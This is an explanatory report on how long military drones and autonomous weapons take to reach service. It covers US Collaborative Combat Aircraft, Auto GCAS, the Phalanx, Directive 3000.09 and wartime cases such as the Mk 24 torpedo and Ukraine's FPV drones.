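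Four of the drones, two of each type, flew from Creech to Tyndall in Florida at the start of December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman's *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026) puts the journey at about 1,785 miles, which the drones had to cover without refuelling because they cannot yet refuel in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that the exercise would be the first live run of the whole sequence, with the drones joining older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He expected it to be small, and thought pilots' trust in the drones would matter as much as whether the radios worked.

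### Bought, tested and fielded

The Air Force has contracts for production aircraft but not yet all the money for them. Aviation Week reported in June that the production award would wait until Congress passed the fiscal 2027 budget. That budget contains the programme's first procurement request, $996.5 million, plus $150 million for parts and materials for the 2028 aircraft. A further $1.37 billion would pay for research and development, bringing the total request to about $2.5 billion. The Air Force had already spent almost $1.91 billion on development since fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The magazine estimated that the procurement money would buy about 40 aircraft at $25 million each, or fewer once spare parts are included.

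The companies started building aircraft without waiting for Congress. General Atomics said on the day of the contract that manufacturing was well under way. In September Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said that aircraft were coming off both production lines. AirPro News' *GA-ASI Delivers FQ-42 Vengeance CCA to U.S. Air Force* (2026) reports a delivery to Creech on 18 September. The experimental unit had been flying at Creech, so the aircraft most likely went to testing and tactics work.

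In September, Meink also said the Air Force intends to have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, doing many of the missions that crewed fighters do now (*Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, DefenseScoop). The 2024 goal was much easier to meet, at just over 100 "on order or delivered".

To meet its two current goals, the Air Force would have to go from about 150 aircraft at the end of the decade to 500 in 2032, adding about 350 in two or three years, or 115 to 175 a year. Its whole request for 2027 listed 108 new aircraft of other types, excluding the B-21 bomber, whose numbers are secret, and a few hand-launched drones. At $25 million each, 350 CCAs would cost about $8.75 billion, so each year's purchase would cost around three to four times the Air Force's 2027 request for CCAs. The Air Force could do this only if several Congresses in a row agreed to pay for it.

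Increment 2 could add to these numbers or compete with them for money. The Air Force first imagined it as an expensive, stealthy aircraft, then reconsidered after war games suggested that large numbers of cheap drones would be more useful in the Pacific. Nine companies received preliminary contracts in late 2025. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, which the Air Force called a strong contender for a later increment, has also flown (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

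No ordinary squadron has received a CCA to use as a wingman, and Trevithick and Altman expect operational fielding toward the end of the decade. If that happens in 2029, the programme lag will be about three years, close to the QF-16's, and the concept lag measured from Have Raider will be about 14 years.

### Australia, Turkey and China

Other countries began after Have Raider, but some reached the later stages before the United States did. The table compares the aircraft on the same steps.

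| Aircraft | First flight | First air-to-air missile launch | Order or production | Use by an ordinary squadron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A (United States) | August 2025 | November 2026, simulated target | Contract, June 2026 | None |
| FQ-44A (United States) | October 2025 | July 2026, simulated target | Contract, June 2026 | None |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | February 2021 | December 2025, target drone | Six ordered, December 2025 | None confirmed |
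| Kizilelma (Turkey) | December 2022 | November 2025, target drone | In production | None confirmed |
| GJ-11 (China) | November 2013 | None published | Not published | Possible |

Boeing's Australian branch developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force, and it first flew more than four years before either American prototype. In December 2025 it destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 while working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. That test came closer to a wingman's job than the American launches of 2026 because it involved a real target and crewed aircraft. The US experimental unit helped operate the MQ-28 at Valiant Shield, a large American exercise in the Pacific, months before the CCAs went to Emerald Flag.

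Australia flew its loyal wingman first but does not yet have a comparable lead in numbers. It ordered six operational aircraft almost five years after the first flight, whereas the US Air Force went from first flight to a production contract in under ten months. The most likely reason is that Australia is a smaller customer. It has a small fighter force and spent several years on test aircraft before committing to operational ones, while the United States had set a requirement for large numbers before its prototypes flew.

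Turkey's Kizilelma is a jet from Baykar, which makes the widely exported Bayraktar TB2. In November 2025, just under three years after its first flight, it shot down a jet-powered target drone with a Turkish radar-guided missile. Baykar started production early and planned its first deliveries to Turkish forces for 2026. Delivery alone would not count as fielding, and the Kizilelma also differs somewhat from the CCA in purpose. Baykar presents it as an unmanned fighter that can work alone as well as beside crewed aircraft, so a squadron that used it only for solo strikes would not have fielded a loyal wingman.

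China is the hardest to place because its armed forces publish so little. The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, developed from a prototype that flew in 2013. The air force paraded it in Beijing in 2019, and official Chinese footage showed one flying with a J-20 stealth fighter in November 2025. A state-owned manufacturer showed a model of a wingman-style drone, the FH-97A, at the Zhuhai air show in 2022, and China displayed several new drones of this type at its parade in September 2025.

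Neither the parade nor the formation flight shows that the J-20's pilot gave the drone a task. Still, the GJ-11 may already be with a regular unit, in which case China could have been the first to bring a loyal wingman into service. Outsiders would need evidence of routine training with fighters to be confident of that, and the Chinese air force has little reason to provide it.

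## Do systems that make their own decisions take longer to field than remotely flown ones?

People remotely flew most of the drones described so far, so those cases show little about how long armed forces take to accept a machine's own decisions. Systems that decide for themselves have generally taken longer to field, though there are few of them and they vary a great deal. The QH-50, the Navy's remotely flown anti-submarine helicopter, reached destroyers about three years after its first pilotless flights. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can choose what to shoot at, took about seven years, and software that pulls an F-16 out of a dive took about 17. At least one autonomous weapon passed flight tests but never entered service. The delay seems to have depended largely on how often the machine might act when nobody wanted it to, and on how much harm that would do.

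### Taking control from an F-16 pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on a crewed fighter that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its autonomy is narrow because it decides only when to step in and has only one manoeuvre. It guards against crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the software can prevent 98 per cent of them.

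The prediction relies on a stored map of the terrain and on the aircraft's position and velocity, as Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explained. It works roughly like this:

1. The computer works out where the aircraft is and looks up the height of the ground ahead.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and repeats the calculation continually.
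3. It compares that path with the ground, adding a margin of height for errors in the map and the navigation.
4. While the escape path stays clear, the software does nothing. When the path is about to touch the margin, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright, pull up, and then return control to the pilot.

Air Combat Command describes a case in which a student pilot blacked out during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell below 4,400 feet, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, judged that the student had less than four seconds to live. The jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

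Burns, whose team worked on the automatic system, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already put six different warning systems for this danger on the F-16, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early. A pilot writing for the aviation site Fighter Sweep remembered false calls to pull up and real ones that came very late.

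Warnings have this problem because they must allow time for a person to react. If a jet is losing 500 feet of height a second and its pilot needs two seconds to notice a warning and move the stick, the warning must sound 1,000 feet higher than the point at which an automatic system would have to act. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so many of those warnings would interrupt safe flying. Software that takes control itself can wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who meant to recover would already have done so. That makes false alarms rarer but more serious, because a mistaken activation pulls the aircraft off its course, perhaps during an attack or next to another aircraft.

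Burns's team concluded that the system had to be "nuisance free", and this requirement probably explains much of the long development. Mark Skoog, who led the project for NASA, dates its start to the mid-1980s in *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In 1997 and 1998 a test F-16 made more than 556 manoeuvres on 49 flights, including dives at the ground and at the sides of mountains. By 2009 engineers had put the software on an upgraded F-16D for further tests at Edwards Air Force Base, according to The Aviationist's *F-16’s automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015). They were still adjusting the predictions, height margins and recovery manoeuvres after 2010 to reduce unwanted activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where a second series of flight tests began in autumn 2011.

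The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in the autumn of 2014, about 17 years after the 1997 flights. The lag would be longer if an aircraft had tested automatic recovery in the 1980s. Some necessary parts arrived late, since GPS only became dependable in the 1990s. But more than a decade passed between the 1998 flights and the tests at Edwards, even though the parts existed. Sponsorship may partly explain the delay. The system's developers included the Pentagon's personnel and readiness office, which does not normally develop flight software. Its involvement suggests that the work was supported as a way to prevent accidents, which gave it less claim on a fighter budget than a new weapon would have had.

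Auto GCAS had saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft by the laboratory's count, which was made in or after 2019, the year the technology moved to the F-35. Auto GCAS and the older warnings make an unusually fair comparison because both were meant to prevent the same crash in the same aircraft. The warnings, which left the decision to the pilot, entered service sooner but did not reduce the accident rate.

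### Weapons that choose their targets

A mistaken activation of Auto GCAS spoils a manoeuvre, but a weapon that picks its own targets may kill the wrong people if it picks the wrong one. Several weapons of this kind nevertheless entered service decades ago.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship. A prototype went to sea for trials in 1973, and the Navy has deployed the gun since 1980, a lag of about seven years. A person normally controls the gun directly, but an operator can switch on an automatic mode when there are more threats than people can track (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Ships have used the gun against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

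Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, describes the Phalanx gun's record as safe. That is broadly fair for a weapon in service so long, but it has had serious accidents. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx kept firing at a falling target drone, and its rounds hit the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, a frigate's Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship Missouri. The Navy kept the gun because a ship under missile attack had little else that could react in time.

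The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy put into service in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo, which then homed on its target as some torpedoes had done since the Second World War. A commander decided where to lay the mines, and after that nobody approved individual attacks.

The Israeli Harpy, in service from the early 1990s, had much more autonomy. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons interviewed by Schneider and Macdonald, explained that the launch crew need not know of a specific radar beforehand, because the Harpy searches a wide area for one. However, it targets only radars, which it can detect by their transmissions, so it does not have to recognise a shape among trees and buildings.

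Scharre also described an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, an American weapon from the 1980s that searched for its targets. An aircraft or other sensor would first report Soviet ships, but they would have moved by the time the missile arrived, so it flew a large search pattern. The open ocean is a simple background, but it also has merchant ships, and the Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s.

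Lockheed Martin built the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition that scanned the ground with a laser, compared the shapes it detected with stored models of vehicles such as missile launchers, and attacked when it found a match. It flew successfully in tests in the early 2000s, but the U.S. Air Force ended the project without buying any.

| System | Where it acts | What it may act on | The person's part | Outcome |
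|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Wherever the F-16 flies over mapped ground | Its own aircraft | Flies the aircraft and can override | Fielded in 2014, after about 17 years |
| Phalanx | Close to one ship | Fast objects approaching the ship | Switches on the automatic mode and can stop it | Deployed in 1980, after about 7 years |
| CAPTOR | A fixed patch of deep sea | Submarines | Chooses where to lay it | In service from 1979 |
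| Harpy | A wide area of land | Radars that are transmitting | Chooses the search area | In service from the early 1990s |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | A large area of sea | Ships | Launches it towards reported ships | In service in the 1980s, then withdrawn |
| LOCAAS | A land battlefield | Vehicles of certain shapes | Chooses the search area | Demonstrated, never fielded |

LOCAAS had the hardest task on this list because a tank can hide under a net or beside a school bus, an enemy can build decoys, and a civilian truck can look like a launcher from some angles. Horowitz's rule of thumb fits these cases well. He writes that the "cleaner" the surroundings, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working without weakening human responsibility. He considers attacks on ships or aircraft much easier than attacks on individual people, and an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons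 to build and test.

The rule does not explain everything. Auto GCAS deals only with the ground, which does not hide or move, and it still took longer than the Phalanx. One difference is that Auto GCAS has more chances to activate when it shouldn't, because it is on during every ordinary training flight, while the Phalanx's automatic mode stays off until someone turns it on in an emergency. LOCAAS also had competition from guided bombs that hit a point a person had chosen, which the Air Force was buying in the early 2000s. That competition may have mattered as much as any unease about LOCAAS's autonomy.

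### Dogfights from simulator to aircraft

Engineers wrote the rules for all the systems in the table. More recent air combat software learns its behaviour by trial and error, which makes its actions harder to predict.

DARPA tested such software in the AlphaDogfight trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns only. The programs fought one another, and the winner then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 instructor wearing a virtual reality headset. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat the instructor in all five rounds. Heron had used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions over a huge number of simulated fights and gradually favours those that score well. Shield AI, which is now competing to supply CCA software, bought Heron in 2021.

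The simulation favoured the software by giving it the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from imperfect sensors. It also allowed head-on gun attacks, which the program was very good at but American pilots may not practise because of the risk of collision. The result was strong evidence that software could out-manoeuvre a skilled pilot under those rules. Because the contest took place in a simulator, it does not start either of the clocks used here.

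The move to a real aircraft took a little over two years. The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards uses to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so software can fly it while pilots on board stand ready to take over. In December 2022, machine-learning programs flew it for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems, but the aircraft did not behave quite as it had in simulation, and engineers revised the programs between flights.

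In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over Edwards, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to attacks in which the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A chose its own manoeuvres, unlike the Firebee in the mock dogfight of 1971, and its safety pilots never had to take control during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won, and neither aircraft fired a weapon, so the flights tested manoeuvring and safety far more than fighting.

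DARPA also studied pilots' trust directly. In one set of flights, a pilot sat in the back of a small jet trainer and worked on a separate combat task while sensors recorded the pilot's physical reactions. Software appeared to be flying the jet, but a safety pilot in front was following the software's instructions by hand. The idea was that a pilot who did not trust the software would keep looking up from the task to check the aircraft.

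The work has since moved towards longer-range fights with several aircraft, where sensors matter more than tight turns. DARPA started a follow-on programme for this, the Air Force planned a new radar for the X-62A, and in 2024 it began adapting a few more F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so that software can fly them. As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any ordinary squadron has software that dogfights by itself. The lag since September 2023 is at least three years and three months, still short compared with Auto GCAS's.

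### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had rules for autonomy in weapons since November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any use of force, but a person does not have to approve each shot. In Horowitz's example, a commander authorises an attack and a pilot launches a missile that then finds its own target. Both have exercised judgment, even though nobody can call the missile back.

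Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the area and time that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Besides these ordinary checks, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, with the research under secretary in the first and the acquisition under secretary in the second.

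Many weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, need no senior approval unless they also have an autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones are also exempt, which covers the Phalanx.
- So are weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

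The directive does not cover mines, so it would not have applied to the CAPTOR, nor would it have applied to Auto GCAS, which is not a weapon. A new weapon like the Harpy or LOCAAS would need both approvals. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and Congress must now receive notice of any waiver.

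The boundary between the categories is still unclear in places. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that an aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm seems semi-autonomous because an operator chose the formation. But if the tanks have scattered before the swarm arrives, it is not clear whether it may search for them one by one.

The rules may soon change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update and a review every year. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available. CSIS wants the update to cover software that assigns targets to other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves.

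### Is policy the brake?

The argument that policy delayed these systems rests mostly on how people in the Pentagon understood it. Lawfare argued that the directive's lack of clarity had cast a shadow over weapons with any degree of autonomy. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review for certain systems without explaining how to get one, and the 2023 version set out the process. Even General Mike Murray, who ran the Army command responsible for future weapons, said in 2021 that he thought current policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another person. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites this as an example of a requirement that does not exist.

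Horowitz makes the same complaint but concludes that the directive is sound. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, and the reviews do not apply to research, prototypes or experiments. He thinks myths about the directive become real barriers because staff avoid proposing weapons they believe are forbidden. His office wrote the directive, so he has an interest in defending it, but the Congressional Research Service also finds no prohibition.

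Before the Pentagon updated its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The policy was about a decade old by then. This could mean that the review had deterred everyone, or that nobody had a weapon ready for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Congress may learn more, because the defence secretary must now report to it every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

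The dates weaken the case for policy as the main cause. LOCAAS ended before the directive existed. Most of the long wait for Auto GCAS also came before the directive, which would not have covered it anyway. Suppliers can impose limits too. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. But none of these limits explains why autonomous air combat is slow to move beyond testing, where the reviews do not apply.

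Testing is the more convincing obstacle, and simple statistics give an idea of its size. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below:

3 ÷ n

If all 556 of the Auto GCAS manoeuvres in 1997 and 1998 had gone perfectly, they would have shown a failure rate below about one in 185. Software flew the X-62A on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and 21 perfect flights would show only that the rate was below about one in seven. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but its results apply to the aircraft only as far as the two match, and the December 2022 flights had already shown differences between them.

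The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the software stays the same. Both assumptions are reasonable for Auto GCAS, since terrain does not react to the aircraft and engineers can work out which dives are hardest. An enemy pilot, however, will look for whatever the software handles worst, possibly something no tester thought of. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the X-62A's 21 flights, so the early flights tested a somewhat different system from the later ones. The directive also requires new tests after such changes, and a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. These rules therefore delay learned software, although any careful air force would want most of the same tests.

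The CCA avoids much of this for now because a person decides on each missile launch, and a drone that works only that way needs no senior review. Horowitz imagines a second-generation CCA that a commander sends out with permission to attack any enemy bomber it identifies. Its airframe might be almost the same as the one now in production, but the Air Force would need both approvals and test evidence that the software could tell a bomber from an airliner.

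## Does war shorten the lag?

Auto GCAS took about 17 years to get from its 1997 flight tests to ordinary F-16s. The armed Predator went from its first missile test to its first strike in less than nine months, during which a war began. Perhaps the speed of adoption depends on need, and a successful demonstration only means that a machine is available when somebody needs it. Grant found something similar in ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes between 1991 and 2015. The services adopted a drone when it solved an existing military problem and its funding was steady. Beliefs and attitudes inside the services strengthened or weakened that pattern.

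War could shorten the lag by making needs urgent and money easier to find. But forces at war also choose designs they can have soon, so wartime projects would look fast even if the fighting did not speed up any particular machine. Comparing easy and hard projects within the same war helps to separate the two effects.

### A flying bomb and a torpedo

Neither the German V-1 nor the American Mk 24 needed an operator after launch. The V-1 was a jet-powered flying bomb whose autopilot kept it on course with gyroscopes and a magnetic compass. The Mk 24 was a torpedo that aircraft dropped near a submerged submarine, and it steered itself towards the noise of the propellers.

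| | V-1 | Mk 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | June 1942 | December 1941 |
| First success | First powered launch, 24 December 1942 | Test against a simulated target, 7 December 1942 |
| First use in war | June 1944 | May 1943 |
| Programme lag | Almost 18 months | About 5 months, or up to 13 |

Germany hurried the V-1 because it was at war, but the war was also partly why the weapon was late. HistoryNet describes the V-1 as cheap and disposable, with a sheet-steel body and plywood wings. Its engine had already helped to power a biplane trainer in April 1941, according to EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed*. Germany planned to start bombarding London in December 1943, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, so the first launches came about six months late. Afterburner's *13 June 1944*, an article on an enthusiast site, blames rivalry among German authorities and repeated changes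 to plans and production priorities. The Allies probably caused some of the delay too. From December 1943, they diverted a large part of their war effort to holding off the German weapons until after the invasion of France, according to a history from the U.S. Department of Defense.

The Mk 24 was a response to German submarines, which were sinking an average of more than 170,000 tons of Allied shipping a month while aircraft rarely managed to destroy them. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, dates the first meeting of its engineers to 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. Two weeks later they had a list of requirements. The torpedo found its target by a simple comparison:

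1. Four underwater microphones sat around its middle, facing left, right, up and down.
2. The torpedo's own body muffled sound from the far side, so the microphone nearest the submarine gave the strongest signal.
3. A circuit compared left with right and turned the rudder towards the louder side.
4. A second circuit did the same for up and down.

A prototype of the Mk 24 homing torpedo passed a test against a simulated target on 7 December 1942, according to a separate Naval Submarine League article. About five months later, on 14 May 1943, an American flying boat sank a U-boat with one. But Bell Telephone Laboratories had been running experimental models in the water since April 1942, and engineers froze the design that October, so the homing must have worked before the December test. Counted from April, the lag could be as long as 13 months. The Mk 24 went on to sink 37 submarines.

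The engineers saved this time without skipping tests. Bell made 192 runs in the water in about six months, and a rival team at Harvard made a similar number. The two teams shared their results, and by one estimate their competition saved a full year. The requirements were also modest. A speed of 12 knots was enough against most submerged submarines, and the torpedo had to fit an existing aircraft bomb rack. To protect friendly ships, a switch turned off the homing above a depth of about 40 feet, and Allied aircraft did not drop the torpedo when working with surface escorts. Despite these precautions, one homing torpedo chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

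Harder torpedo projects in the same war moved much more slowly. American engineers also began work in 1942 on active homing, in which the torpedo sends out pulses of sound and steers by the echoes. They had to fit a vacuum-tube sonar into less than two cubic feet and keep the torpedo from steering toward echoes off the surface and the seabed. The first such torpedo made a fully controlled run only in early 1944, and none saw combat. Germany had begun developing homing torpedoes in the mid-1930s, but the work lapsed from 1939 to 1942 because leaders expected a short war and gave it low priority. The idea of a homing torpedo dated from early in the century, and U-boats had made it valuable in the First World War, but the electronics it needed did not exist until the 1930s.

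### From the Bekaa Valley to the Pioneer

Israel's case separates need from war more clearly, because Israel identified the need in one war and met it before the next. In October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian missile batteries shot down dozens of Israeli aircraft. Israeli companies then developed two small propeller drones, the Mastiff and the Scout, which sent live television pictures to the ground. When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, it used these drones to watch Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley and decoys to get the Syrian crews to switch on their radars. Israeli forces destroyed most of the batteries in a single day.

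The lag was shorter than the nearly nine years between the two wars, because the drones were already in service before the invasion. Israel did most of the development in peacetime, with Syrian missiles nearby. A lasting threat can apparently have some of the same effect on the lag as a war.

The US Navy then bought the Pioneer, a drone related to the Israeli ones, from Israel Aircraft Industries and the American company AAI. The Navy had lost two aircraft in a raid on Syrian positions in Lebanon in December 1983, and John Lehman, the Navy secretary, wanted a cheap drone that could also spot targets for battleship guns. The Pioneer was aboard the battleship Iowa in 1986, about a year after the Navy chose it. Early Pioneers crashed repeatedly at sea, partly because of radio interference from the ship, and the Navy had to pay for extra engineering to make them usable. They proved useful in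 the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi soldiers surrendered to one. Grant includes the Pioneer among the Navy's cases and classes it as a low-end drone. The Navy got it quickly without a war of its own because Israel had already done the development and shown the drone's value.

### Ukraine's small attack drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing the picture from its camera. Ukraine's FPVs grew out of hobby racing drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) dates their arrival as a strike weapon to early 2023. The study, written for the French institute Ifri, is based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials. Ukrainian units had been using commercial quadcopters since 2014, mostly to scout.

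Production then grew faster than for any other drone described here. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study with 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs a year, about 900 times as many. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. Molloy gives only about 10,000 a month for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 2 million FPVs that Kostiuk and colleagues report for that year. The growth in use is therefore less certain than the growth in production.

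Need was part of the reason. Shortages of artillery shells left units with few other ways to hit Russian troops, and neither side controlled the air above the front. *Дрони стали головною зброєю* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, put the verified targets hit since January at over 800,000 and the drones' share of all hits at more than 90 per cent. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) puts the share at 95 per cent by September, when Fedorov had left office. Fedorov championed the drone programme, so these numbers may overstate its success. Field research gives somewhat lower figures. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 per cent of losses in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2025.

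Ukraine's way of buying drones also gets them from workshop to unit faster. Brave1, a state agency that deals with more than 2,000 firms, gives companies grants and connects them with official buyers. Under a government scheme, units earn points for hits they can confirm on video and exchange the points for equipment. The results also show which weapons work. The Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs mostly at night, ranked as the most effective strike system of 2025. Charities raise money for equipment and train operators. Money is still a limit, since the government could afford only about a third of what Ukrainian industry could make.

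Soldiers also tell manufacturers what has stopped working, and the manufacturers change it. In 2023 most FPVs used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. As Russian jammers covered those, the drones spread to frequencies between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the jammers at the front could cover. Major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks. This speed also produced a confusing variety of models, which the industry has only recently begun to standardise.

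Even so, units under jamming waited about two years for one invention they needed, until its cable became affordable. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that in 2022 the company built an FPV that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. But 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, more than most drones. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist identified Russian drones flying on fibre. Ukrainians copied them within a week, but large-scale production came only over the following year. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The National Guard may be unusual, because the Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine relies on cable far less than Russia does. It also reports that a 50-kilometre spool costs around $2,500, up from about $300, while an ordinary FPV can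 cost as little as $350.

### Software for the last seconds

Jamming often cuts the radio link just before a drone hits. Terminal guidance software then takes over. The pilot marks a target in the camera picture, and the software follows that part of the image and steers towards it even if the pilot loses contact. The Maverick missile that an American drone fired in 1971 also locked on to an image, so the function is more than fifty years old, but Ukraine lacked a version small and cheap enough for an FPV drone.

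Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that Russia was early to put a feature of this kind on the Lancet, a larger attack drone, and then apparently abandoned it. Terminal guidance was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in February 2024, and reports of Ukrainian drones using it began to appear that autumn. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described AI features on new drones as limited. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPVs and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The lag from the first working Ukrainian versions to wide use was therefore probably about a year or less, though it would be longer if counted from the Lancet.

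Neither the government nor field researchers appear to have published what share of drones had the software by late 2026. In early 2025 Ukraine's ambitions implied about a million such drones, each three or four times as likely to hit its target as an ordinary one, but it is unclear whether production reached that level.

The software is also much less autonomous than descriptions of "AI drones" suggest. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues likewise found that people keep control of decisions to kill. Terminal guidance, like that of a homing missile, completes an attack that a pilot has already chosen.

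The war removed one obstacle that slows such software in peacetime, the shortage of trials. If only a tenth of the drones Ukraine used in 2025 had carried terminal guidance, crews would have made 30,000 attempts in about six weeks, enough to test for a failure rate of one in 10,000. Each miss cost a few hundred dollars. Engineers could learn a great deal from so many flights, but the lessons are rougher than those from a test range because crews often cannot tell whether jamming, the pilot or the software caused a miss.

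### Replicator and LUCAS

The United States has twice tried to reach wartime speed through orders from senior officials. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In August 2025, as that period ended, the moderator of a Brookings (2025) panel recalled that the systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose and able to work alone or in swarms, in the air, on land and at sea.

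Replicator delivered hundreds of drones to the forces in two years, which is quick by Pentagon standards but far short of the promise. T.S. Allen, who had directed the program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told a panel that thousands more were on contract when he left (Aviation Today, 2025). He called this a success and stressed that the drones had gone to the forces and not just to an exercise. Other current and former officials also spoke of hundreds (DefenseScoop, 2025), but the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025).

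Responsible Statecraft, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, gives several reasons. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or slow to make in large numbers. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command many different drones at once, which the plan depended on. It has since moved the whole effort to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under Special Operations Command.

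LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, was a much simpler project. It is a propeller drone that flies to a target and explodes. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes it as a copy of the Shahed, the Iranian drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine in huge numbers. The related FLM 136 model has a range of around 500 miles, carries up to 40 pounds and costs about $35,000 (Defense News, 2026).

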